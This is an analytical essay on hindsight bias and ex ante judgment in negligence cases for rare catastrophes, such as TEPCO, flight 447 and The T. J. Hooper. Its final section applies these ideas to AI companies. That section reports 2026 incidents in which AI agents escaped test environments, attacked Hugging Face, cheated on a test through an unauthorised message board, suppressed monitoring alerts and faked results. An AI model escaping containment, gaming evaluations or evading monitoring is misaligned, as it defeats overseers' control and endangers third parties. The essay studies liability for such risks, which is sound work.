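A bridges unit with 500 structures may receive many emails about rusty handrails, and an airline's crews report many kinds of fault. A court would need to know how many other warnings were waiting, and how serious they looked, to judge fairly how much attention one warning deserved. The Milan judge partly addressed this by considering how few staff the unit had, and then relied on a precaution that required almost none of their time.

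Prosecutors who charge a company do not have to prove that a particular person was negligent, a requirement that hampered prosecutors in Japan. The Paris judges described an "accumulation" of faults by each company over time, and did not have to find one executive who had known about the probes, rated the failure and approved the training. Courts can still convict individuals when the evidence is good enough, as in the Milan case.

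The fines for convicted companies are also small. Airbus and Air France each received the maximum of 225,000 euros, less than 1,000 euros for each person who died. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that a Paris court imposed the same maximum on the Spanish airline Swiftair in September 2026 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on flight 447 and heads a Brazilian victims' association, told the Associated Press that he still wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. For companies as large as Airbus and Air France, reputational damage probably matters much more than the fine.

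## Whether guarding against hindsight shields those who accept rare catastrophic risks

Airbus and Air France had many reports of frozen probes before flight 447 crashed, and the Milan officials had photographs of the corroded handrail. A company whose danger has never shown itself has less to fear from a court that judges *ex ante*. This suggests a general argument that the method protects people who accept rare, catastrophic risks:

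1. A court that judges *ex ante* sets aside the fact that the disaster happened.
2. Before a rare disaster, the record nearly always shows a low probability and divided experts.
3. Judges who cannot settle the probability turn to regulations and industry practice, which may have the same blind spot as the accused.
4. Criminal courts resolve any remaining doubt in favour of the accused.
5. So people who knowingly accept a small chance of a catastrophe go unpunished when it happens.

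The argument fits the TEPCO acquittals fairly well. But any of the first four steps could lead to an acquittal, and only the first is about hindsight.

### What a court loses by ignoring the outcome

Removing hindsight bias does not deprive the prosecution of anything it was entitled to, because a judge's feeling that the tsunami was bound to come is not evidence of what TEPCO's executives knew in 2008.

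However, a court that completely ignored the disaster would lose some legitimate evidence. As Sanchirico points out, an accident can provide clues to what people knew beforehand but are now unable or unwilling to reveal. The Fukushima courts would have lost little, because they had minutes, emails and testimony about what the executives had heard.

### Low probabilities, doubt and the line a court draws

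The record before a rare disaster does not always look reassuring. Some disasters are rare because several failures must happen together, and each failure may be common on its own, as the icing of airspeed probes was. The record is more likely to look reassuring before a disaster such as a large tsunami, which may arrive without any smaller one to warn people.

Even when the record shows a low probability, a court will acquit on that basis only if its test requires a higher one. Suppose a judge with no hindsight bias thinks a plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen. On a cost-benefit test, she would find it negligent to omit any fully effective precaution that cost less than about 1.3 billion yen a year. Another judge's hindsight bias doubles the estimated chance to about 1 in 5,000, but he acquits despite his higher estimate because his test requires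 a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

A bias that added ten percentage points to every estimate would push any small probability over the legal threshold, whether or not the accused had received any warning. A legislature that wants to convict more people who accept small risks of catastrophe can instead lower the required probability, which would at least keep the verdict tied to what the accused could have known.

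The burden of proof would protect these defendants even if hindsight bias did not exist. Peters reports that Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed raising the burden of proof in civil cases to "clear and convincing" evidence to offset jurors' hindsight bias. They recognised that this might overcorrect, and Rachlinski rejected the idea as too blunt. Criminal courts already require stronger proof than "clear and convincing" evidence, for reasons unrelated to hindsight. This stronger standard protects the accused less when the prosecution has to prove only that a careful operator would have given a disputed forecast some weight.

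### Fifty sites and one trial

Suppose 50 independent sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and each runs for 30 years. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(50 × 30), or about 14 percent. For any particular site, it is about 0.3 percent.

After a disaster, prosecutors investigate the site where it happened. The court can correctly find that its managers had faced a risk of only 1 in 10,000 a year. It would have found the same about any of the other sites. If that risk is too low to create a duty, the public bears a 14 percent chance of a disaster for which no court will convict anyone.

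Looking only at the unlucky site can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose ten of the 50 sites have an alarming memo in their files. If the memos have no connection with the real danger, there is still a 1 in 5 chance that a disaster site will have one. Prosecutors will find that memo but not the other nine, because nobody searches the files of a plant where nothing happened. If the sites with memos are in fact ten times as dangerous as the others, the chance that a disaster site has one rises to about 71 percent. A court cannot tell from a single memo which of these situations it is dealing with. A sample of files from the other sites could help, and all of that evidence would predate the disaster.

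Rarity also limits how much any punishment after a disaster can deter. A manager who runs one of these sites for five years has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster in that time. Even if conviction were certain and always brought the five-year maximum for professional negligence, the expected sentence would be less than one day. People do not think about prison in averages, and one famous trial may frighten executives more than such a small expected sentence would. But by this estimate, a court could gain only a little deterrence by judging more harshly after the event.

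### When a whole industry is careless

When the probability of a catastrophe is disputed, regulations and common practice give judges a definite standard for assessing the accused's conduct. In the TEPCO case, the Supreme Court of Japan considered what regulators and local governments had done. But if those bodies had made the same mistake as TEPCO, the comparison could not reveal it.

American courts have a well-known precedent for looking past common practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when they met an easterly gale off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank. Hand (1932) recounts in *The T. J. Hooper* that the trial judge had found the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no radio receivers that could pick up weather warnings. With a warning, they could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater.

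According to Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridged text of the opinion for economics students, four other tows did shelter there. A morning forecast of increasing wind had influenced the masters who testified. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their crews' private radio sets, which were not working, so they missed both that forecast and an evening forecast of stronger winds.

Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios. Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

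This principle is broader than the case required. The industry had no settled custom against radios, an adequate radio was cheap, and Hand remarked that March gales were not unusual in those waters. The tug owner also stood to lose only money. A court asked to imprison someone for omitting an expensive defence against an unprecedented tsunami would have to go much further than Hand did.

The English Court of Appeal came somewhat closer to that situation in 1968, in another civil case. A doctor had not given penicillin to a maternity patient with septic spots, although he knew that the bacteria could cause puerperal fever, a dangerous infection after childbirth. The court found him negligent, even though several distinguished doctors testified that they would not have given it either. Lord Justice Sachs said that when a profession knowingly takes a risk of grave danger, judges must examine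 the practice anxiously, however small the risk, particularly if it can be avoided easily and inexpensively.

Hand also reasoned that a court could at least say that the operators who had thought radios necessary were right. That reasoning can reintroduce hindsight bias, because in a large industry somebody will have adopted almost any precaution, and after an accident everyone notices the one that would have helped. Some Japanese railways had fitted automatic train stops at curves before the Amagasaki derailment, and Japan Atomic Power had strengthened its Tokai plant before the tsunami. To use such examples fairly, a court has to ask why the minority acted and whether its reasons were good at the time. The case for a radio was obvious to anyone who sailed in bad weather. The railway example gave the prosecution much weaker support because none of the railways had chosen which curves to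 equip based on the risk of overturning.

Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that rational companies across an industry may all miss a worthwhile precaution because no single company gains enough from investigating it. For example, a study that costs 50 million yen and saves each of 20 companies 10 million is worth 200 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. Hemel takes this as a reason for courts to look beyond industry custom. This argument does not explain TEPCO's inaction well, since TEPCO had already paid for the calculation that showed the danger.

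Relying on industry practice can also build the industry's optimism into the legal standard. Measures against hindsight bias correct the judge's estimate of the risk but not the executive's, which may have been too low because nothing had gone wrong so far or because admitting the danger would have been expensive. If everyone in an industry mistook a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 100,000, a judge who perfectly reconstructed their view would make the same mistake.

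In principle this should not help the accused, because the legal test is what a careful person would have foreseen. But judges learn what careful people foresaw largely from what the industry did. Peters also describes a common error that favours defendants: people underestimate how likely a complicated system is to fail when any one of many faults would be enough. A judge can make this error even without any hindsight bias.

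### The incentive not to investigate

The old objection that ignorance protects managers also applies to safety studies. An executive may prefer not to commission a study that would make a danger foreseeable, because without it the prosecution would have to prove what the study would have found.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reviews economic models of how liability rules affect a company's incentive to investigate its risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Steven Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that such a company has good reason to learn about its risks, because it bears the cost of choosing the wrong precautions. Under a negligence rule, Shavell found that the incentive depends on details such as whether courts consider the decision to investigate or only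 the care taken. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence could encourage too much investigation, since a company that meets the required standard escapes liability.

These results assume that companies have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make ignorance the better choice. A company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous can insure against the average risk, while one that investigates may learn that it faces much higher costs. Their model assumes that courts can observe a company's precautions perfectly, and it does not cover uninsurable penalties such as prison.

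Even without insurance, a company can benefit financially from not knowing about a risk when the harm would be rare and very large. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its plant faces a serious hazard. A study costing 0.1 billion yen would show whether the hazard is real. If it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster causing 2 trillion yen of harm, and complete protection would cost 10 billion yen. The plant will run for another 20 years, and the company can lose at most 100 billion yen.

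| What the company does | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates, and protects the plant if necessary | 1.1 billion yen | 1.1 billion yen |
| Does not investigate, and courts excuse its ignorance | 0 | 4 billion yen |
| Does not investigate, and courts always make it pay | 0.2 billion yen | 4 billion yen |

The study is clearly worthwhile for society, but the company saves money by skipping it, even if courts never accept ignorance as an excuse, because the disaster is unlikely and the company could pay for only a twentieth of the harm. A regulator could change the company's decision by reliably fining it 2 billion yen for skipping the study, whether or not anything went wrong.

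### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the behaviour of people who could cause more harm than they can pay for. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *L* the loss. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. But a company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. Under strict liability, if it cares only about average costs, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* and takes too little care. It may also start an activity that is not worth the risk. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

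He found the problem less severe under a negligence rule. Suppose such a utility has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a precaution costing $70,000 a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the utility's expected payments from $100,000 to $50,000, so the utility saves money by omitting it. Under negligence, a utility that takes the precaution isn't liable, so it spends $70,000 to avoid $100,000 in expected payments.

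This advantage depends on courts finding the utility negligent when it omits the precaution. If courts did so only half the time, its expected saving would fall to $50,000 and it would omit the precaution again. If they considered a 1 in 1,000 chance too remote to create any duty, the negligence rule would give the utility no incentive, while strict liability would still give it some. For rare catastrophes, a high foreseeability threshold can therefore cancel the benefit that Shavell found in negligence.

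Shavell considers criminal punishment as one remedy, because prison can influence people who have no more money to lose, though it is costly for society. He also discusses compulsory insurance, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a company is and adjust its premiums. If they cannot, an insured company may take even less care. A legislature could instead require companies to have enough assets to cover the harm, but this would exclude some whose activities are worth the risk. In a later model, Shavell (2005) again finds that people whose assets are smaller than the potential harm engage in risky activities too often.

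Pommey (2026) shows that it also matters who inside a firm pays. In the standard theory, a regulator can divide a penalty between an employer and an employee in any way without changing how much care they take. But the division does affect their care when they cannot pay in full, and in some cases the regulator should impose the whole penalty on the employer. This supports holding companies or their leaders responsible for an engineer's omission, although the model covers only financial penalties, not prison.

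### Whether hindsight bias makes up for weak deterrence

Peters suggests that hindsight bias may make up for the many negligent injuries over which nobody sues. His suggestion draws on what economists call the theory of the second best, which holds that correcting one of a system's faults can make the whole system worse if the faults were offsetting each other. Removing the bias alone could leave doctors with even less reason to be careful.

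Other scholars whom Peters discusses prefer to remove or avoid the bias. Korobkin and Ulen favour wider use of strict liability and more safety regulation in advance, so that courts have less past conduct to judge. Peters calls verdicts influenced by hindsight unjust and inefficient, but he advises waiting for better evidence before adopting reforms that mainly help defendants.

The argument also omits the effect of hindsight bias on careful people. Deterrence depends on how differently courts treat careful and careless people. Suppose that after an accident, courts without hindsight bias would find against 60 percent of careless defendants and 10 percent of careful ones. If the bias raised those figures to 80 and 40 percent, courts would punish more people, but the difference would shrink from 50 points to 40. It is not known whether real courts behave this way, but they could, because the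 rate for careful defendants starts lower and has more room to rise.

The offset is also less relevant to catastrophes than to medical injuries. After Fukushima, many victims sued. Harms on that scale are under-deterred mostly because they are rare and the company cannot pay for them, and harsher findings of negligence do not increase what it can pay.

### The case for accepting the acquittals

Roese and Vohs note that many countries' laws allow courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. This keeps a manager who took all reasonable care from going to prison because of an earthquake.

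The example of the 50 sites gives defendants another argument. If the government knows that each site has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and licenses all of them, it has accepted a 14 percent chance of a disaster in return for what the sites produce. The manager of the unlucky site took the same risk as the other 49, with official permission. Imprisoning him would punish one person, picked by chance, for a decision the government had made for everyone. This defence is much weaker when the government did not know the risk because the company withheld its calculations.

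Punishment in hindsight could also make managers too cautious. Peters expects biased civil verdicts to encourage more spending on accident prevention than foreseeable risks justify. But he thinks that if the bias were extreme, companies would take only sensible care and accept liability for the accidents that still happened. Executives cannot treat prison as a business expense, so criminal courts might push them further, towards closing useful plants or refusing to approve anything new.

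Sanchirico cites an argument by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar that manufacturers fail to adopt new precautions because they fear hindsight bias. One possible reason is that an improvement can make the older design look careless.

People may also stop writing warnings down. TEPCO's 2008 calculation became central to the prosecution because the company had commissioned and kept it. An engineer who has seen colleagues interrogated over a cautious email may mention the next problem by phone, and the company is then less likely to deal with it. Researchers would find this hard to measure because unwritten warnings leave no record to count.

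Hindsight makes an old warning look more damning, which discourages people from writing one. Strict *ex ante* judgment does not solve this problem, because a court that relies only on a company's files rewards the company for leaving warnings out of them. A legal duty to record safety concerns, with a penalty for breaking it, would address both dangers.

### Punishing the risk before the disaster

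Criminal law can punish people for creating a danger even when no harm follows, as it does with drunk drivers who get home safely. Legislators could likewise make it an offence to run a plant without a required safeguard, to omit a required safety study or to withhold its results from the regulator. These offences would apply at all 50 sites in the example. If inspectors caught one offender in ten, a 30-day sentence would amount to an expected penalty of three days. That is more than three times the expected penalty for a manager who would be certain to receive a five-year sentence if a disaster happened during their five years in charge.

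If no disaster has happened, the judges have no outcome to disregard, and the prosecution would not have to prove that a precaution would have prevented the harm, which was a major obstacle in the TEPCO case. Justice Kusano suggested a charge of failing to report the 2008 calculation, but this was a form of professional negligence, so it would still have required proof that the failure caused the deaths. A separate offence of withholding safety information would not require proof of causation.

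These offences are difficult to define for dangers that nobody has experienced. If the offence is breaking a specific rule, it covers only hazards that regulators have already considered. If it is creating "a serious danger", the court has to decide how probable a disaster must be to qualify, and judges who have not seen the disaster may take a small probability too lightly.

Duties to investigate and report are easier to enforce, because a court usually does not have to estimate the probability of a disaster to decide whether a company performed them. Regulators would still have to specify which dangers companies must study and which results they must report, since a regulator who received every speculative calculation might overlook the important ones.

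Liability without fault avoids the question of foreseeability. Under Japan's 1961 law on compensation for nuclear damage, a plant's operator must compensate victims even if it was not negligent, except after an exceptionally grave natural disaster. This helps victims, but it did not lead TEPCO to protect Fukushima Daiichi in time. One company's conduct is weak evidence about deterrence, though it is consistent with Shavell's account of harms too large to pay for.

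Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. Regulators often know too little about a company's risks to require the right precautions, while liability deters too little when victims may not sue or the company cannot pay in full. An enforceable duty to report would have given TEPCO's regulator the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate years earlier, but officials would still have had to decide how seriously to take the forecast behind it.

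## Applying the ex ante standard to decisions about AI systems

Suppose the safety team at an AI company warns that agents running on its newest model might escape their test environment and shut down hospital computers. (Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The team estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of this over the next year. The research department thinks that figure is far too high. The chief executive and the head of research read both opinions and keep training the model. Four months later, agents running on the model disable several hospital networks and patients die.

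If the two executives stood trial in Japan for professional negligence, the judges would have to work out what the executives could have foreseen before the agents reached the hospitals, as the TEPCO courts did for the tsunami. The prosecutors would have one advantage that those in the TEPCO case lacked, because several similar but smaller accidents had already happened by the end of 2026.

### What the 2026 incidents would prove

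In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in an August technical report on the incident that much of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the model's full ability.

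Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

Anyone deciding what to do with a similar model after August 2026 could read these reports, so a later court could fairly count them as part of what AI executives knew. It is harder to say what OpenAI should have foreseen before the attack of 11 to 13 July. The table lists what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided, according to the technical report.

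| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level break-in to a shared software service and took it offline |
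| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | Staff linked it to the attack on Hugging Face and began containment |

A judge would have to read the full timeline carefully, because it combines what people noticed at the time with what investigators pieced together later. Agents took over the shared software service on 26 June, but responders found evidence of the takeover only on 5 July. Someone reading the events in order could easily assume that the staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew about it.

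On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. These are untested allegations in a civil case. The decision of 27 June gives them real support, since staff knew by then that agents were using a shared service in a way nobody had intended, but the word "entirely" is harder to defend. One of the METR investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, and described what had surprised her. An expert can be surprised by the scale of an attack and still have expected some kind of escape, so both descriptions could be partly right.

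OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A criminal court would still have to decide whether those signals were strong enough at the time to warrant an earlier response.

### The date a court would fix

The TEPCO judges asked what the executives knew in early March 2011 because a shutdown ordered by then could still have prevented the accident. A pause in training or testing also takes effect almost at once, so a court could judge the hypothetical executives by what they knew shortly before their agents escaped. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them and the company cannot take them back, so the court would have to judge the executives by what they knew on the day of release. If the company instead runs the model only on its own computers, it can withdraw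 the model later, so warnings that arrive after release still count.

The choice of preventive measure matters here as much as it did for TEPCO. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found by 6 July, but from 8 July agents got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. Stopping only the June test might therefore have achieved little. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep all such tests stopped until it had a much stronger barrier. The TEPCO judges likewise found that only a shutdown would have worked. But an AI company can leave a hacking test switched off much more easily than a power company can close a nuclear plant.

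Knowledge about AI also changes much faster than knowledge about tsunamis. The TEPCO judges had to consider nearly nine years in which the main forecast stayed the same. By contrast, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and that a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An executive who took a risk in May had much less warning than one who took the same risk in November. Judges in 2030 might easily assume that everybody knew the danger throughout 2026.

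The model may also change after testing. If the safety team tested a version from March and the company trained it further until July, the prosecution would have to show that the March results were still relevant to the July model. The defence could argue that the later training had made the model safer, but would need records from before the accident to support this.

### What the executives had been told

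A company's executives often know less than its staff. OpenAI says that even the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. If that is correct, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that someone higher up could have foreseen the attack. In the Japanese cases, the defendants with the strongest defense were also those who had heard the least, such as TEPCO's chairman Katsumata.

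In the hypothetical, both executives have read the warning, so they are closer to Muto. The Tokyo High Court accepted that he could rely on the doubts of the responsible department. The executives could make that argument only if they had followed their safety team, but they relied instead on the research department, which wanted to continue the work. A court could ask whether they had any reason to prefer its opinion besides the fact that it let them continue.

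People who released a model despite a safety team's warning might argue that the team had objected to every earlier model and nothing had happened. This argument would be weak if the team had warned of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If the team had been right that each of 20 earlier models carried that risk, there would still have been a 98 percent chance of no accident.

A court would also have public warnings as evidence. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) quotes this from a court filing, along with his view that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The developers' published risk reports would show what each company had considered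 by a given date, although a reassuring report might help the defence.

Christiano was well informed and had a formal role at the company, but his warning did not identify a particular model or test. In the JR West case, a similarly general awareness that speeding trains can overturn was not enough to convict. The safety team's memo is more specific because it names the model, the escape and the hospitals. If the agents had instead shut down a water supply, the prosecution would have to argue that the executives could have foreseen the essentials of what happened even though the memo named hospitals.

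The Ikoma tunnel decision would support that argument, because the technician there had created the danger himself. TEPCO did not cause the earthquake, but an AI company trains the model, chooses its tasks and decides which safeguards to remove. If its agents escape through an unknown flaw in someone else's software, a court could reasonably hold that the executives needed to foresee only that the agents might escape, not how. It might still acquit them if nothing had suggested that an escape could kill people.

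### Whether the warning conveys a realistic possibility

Under the TEPCO courts' test, the executives could be convicted only if the warning conveyed a realistic possibility of the harm. Seismologists had a 400-year record of earthquakes to help them assess that possibility. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing mass deaths, so the safety team's 1 in 1,000 figure is a personal estimate. A court would have to examine the reasons behind the estimate to decide how much weight to give it.

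Some of those reasons could be based on incident counts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At the same rate, a company carrying out 100,000 such runs should expect about four affected runs. An escape can therefore be very unlikely in any one test but likely over a whole testing programme.

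No such count exists for the next step, from an escape to mass harm. Suppose a company's agents have escaped 80 times and nobody has died. If each escape had a 3 percent chance of killing people, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of seeing no deaths in 80 escapes. The record therefore could not prove either the executives' claim that the danger was negligible or the prosecution's claim that it was serious. Most of the disagreement between the two departments would probably be about this step.

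The way a court combines expert opinions could decide the case. Suppose five specialists put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 45, but the middle answer is 1 in 1,000. Either could be defensible, and someone who knows that the disaster happened may prefer the higher one without noticing why. Estimates of AI risk could vary even more than the seismologists' answers did in the TEPCO case. A company could reduce this problem by writing down, before each decision, how it will combine its experts' estimates and what result would make it stop.

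The defence might also say that the tests exaggerated the danger because the company had removed the model's normal safeguards. This would be a good argument if the executives had released the model with the safeguards on, but it would not help executives who kept running the tests, because a model that escaped during testing would not have those safeguards.

### Rules and industry practice

Without a reliable probability, the judges would look at regulations and at what other AI companies did. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts could not say clearly how existing US law applied to break-ins by AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, might apply, but it is mostly about people who access a computer intentionally. A Japanese court might have even less legal guidance.

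Industry practice could support either side. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a negligence trial, judges could take this to mean that OpenAI was no less careful than its competitors. But the statement also implies that all the labs could foresee the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Learned Hand's remark that a whole industry may lag behind would fit this case better than the tsunami, because the companies had their own incidents to learn from.

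Comparing companies can bring in hindsight when they acted at different times. On 23 July Anthropic noticed signs that its models might have had internet access during tests, and it suspended all its hacking tests that day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic was reviewing its tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. OpenAI's staff had let a test continue despite an alert on 27 June, before that disclosure. A court could use Anthropic's response as a standard for decisions made from late July onwards, but it would need other evidence of what a careful company would have done in June.

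A company's own safety rules avoid this difficulty because it wrote them before the accident. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. But if courts relied heavily on such rules, a company with strict rules would be easier to convict than one with none, and companies would have a reason to promise less.

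### How burdensome a pause would look

Closing a nuclear plant can threaten the electricity supply, whereas pausing the training of a model mainly harms the company and its investors, and perhaps people who would have benefited from the model sooner. A court using a sliding scale should therefore require less foresight for a pause in training than for a plant closure. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already depend on would be a heavier measure, closer to what the prosecution demanded of TEPCO.

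The events of 2026 suggest that a pause is possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its work and delayed the release of its Astra model. In September the company said it had also paused training of its most capable models, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training at Anthropic.

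These pauses are good evidence that the companies could stop, but weak evidence that they should have stopped earlier. They came after break-ins that made a pause much easier to justify to employees and investors. An executive who stopped work because of a disputed memo would have had to defend the decision without a break-in to point to.

A cost-benefit test would not always favour a pause either. Suppose the hospital disaster would cost 10 trillion yen, and a pause would let the company make changes that halve the 1 in 1,000 chance estimated by the safety team. On average, the pause would prevent 5 billion yen of harm, which might be less than the pause would cost a large AI company. If the possible harm were 100 times greater, the pause would be worth 500 billion yen. Cheaper measures, such as running the tests on computers with no connection to other networks, would be easier to justify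 at almost any of these figures.

The prosecutors would also have to say what the company should have done during the pause. If it had stopped for two weeks and then continued in the same way, the disaster might have happened two weeks later. As in the TEPCO case, the prosecutors might fail to prove that the harm was avoidable even after convincing the judges that the executives should have foreseen it.

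### Investigations in the United States

By late November 2026, two American states had announced criminal investigations involving AI companies. Florida's investigation concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Police say the alleged gunman got advice from ChatGPT on weapons and on the best place and time to attack. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the state began its inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 and made it a criminal one two weeks later. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies on 18 November over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies.

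Press reports up to late November mention no charges in either state, and an investigation may not lead to any. Neither inquiry closely resembles the hypothetical. Florida's inquiry depends on what a chatbot told a particular user, and nobody has reported deaths from the suspected bank break-ins.

The Florida investigation raises the question of what individuals knew, which also troubled the Japanese courts. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said his office was examining how much executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they had been. In WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), he also acknowledged that a state cannot imprison a company. He proposed a law that would punish companies with fines, payments to victims, outside monitors and possibly a suspension of business in the state.

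Other states have used civil powers. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama had already sent one in August. California wants financial penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. In deciding what OpenAI must do in future tests, the judge may use everything the attack revealed, including dangers nobody could have foreseen in June. Hindsight could bias a decision on penalties for past conduct, although California's case rests partly on alleged misleading statements, which a court can check against what OpenAI knew when it made them.

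### Duties that apply before any harm

A legislature can avoid much of the hindsight problem by setting AI companies' duties before an accident happens. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

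A regulator can check whether a company tested its model or reported an incident without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. Deciding whether the company reduced the risk enough still takes judgment, and an inspector who makes it after a disaster may be prone to hindsight bias like anyone else. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI used internally and never planned to sell.

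New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar duty would have suited the TEPCO case, where the company withheld its tsunami calculation for almost three years. Such a duty can still leave open what counts as an incident. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

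SB 315 in Illinois provides for audits. An auditor who examines a company's precautions before an accident does not know the outcome, so the audit report would be better evidence than an expert's reconstruction years later. A court could compare the auditor's conclusions with what the executives did. The report could also protect executives who followed the auditor's advice, even if the auditor had missed the danger. An audit therefore helps most when the auditor is independent and can see the company's internal test results.

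Japan regulates AI more lightly. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 is meant to encourage the development and use of AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate problems and give guidance, but the act contains no penalties. If the hypothetical trial took place in Japan, the executives could argue, as JR West's presidents did, that no regulation required the precaution they omitted. Official guidance might still help the prosecution if it addressed the specific danger, because the judges could treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

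### Civil liability for catastrophic AI risk

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2024 by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is the best-known proposal for making AI companies pay for catastrophic risks. Weil doubts that ordinary negligence law is enough. Even a careful developer may not know how to make a powerful model safe, so an injured person might be unable to name a reasonable precaution that the company left out. The most important choice may have been to build or release the model at all, which negligence cases rarely examine. Weil therefore argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make companies strictly liable for the harm and remove most of the argument about what they should have done.

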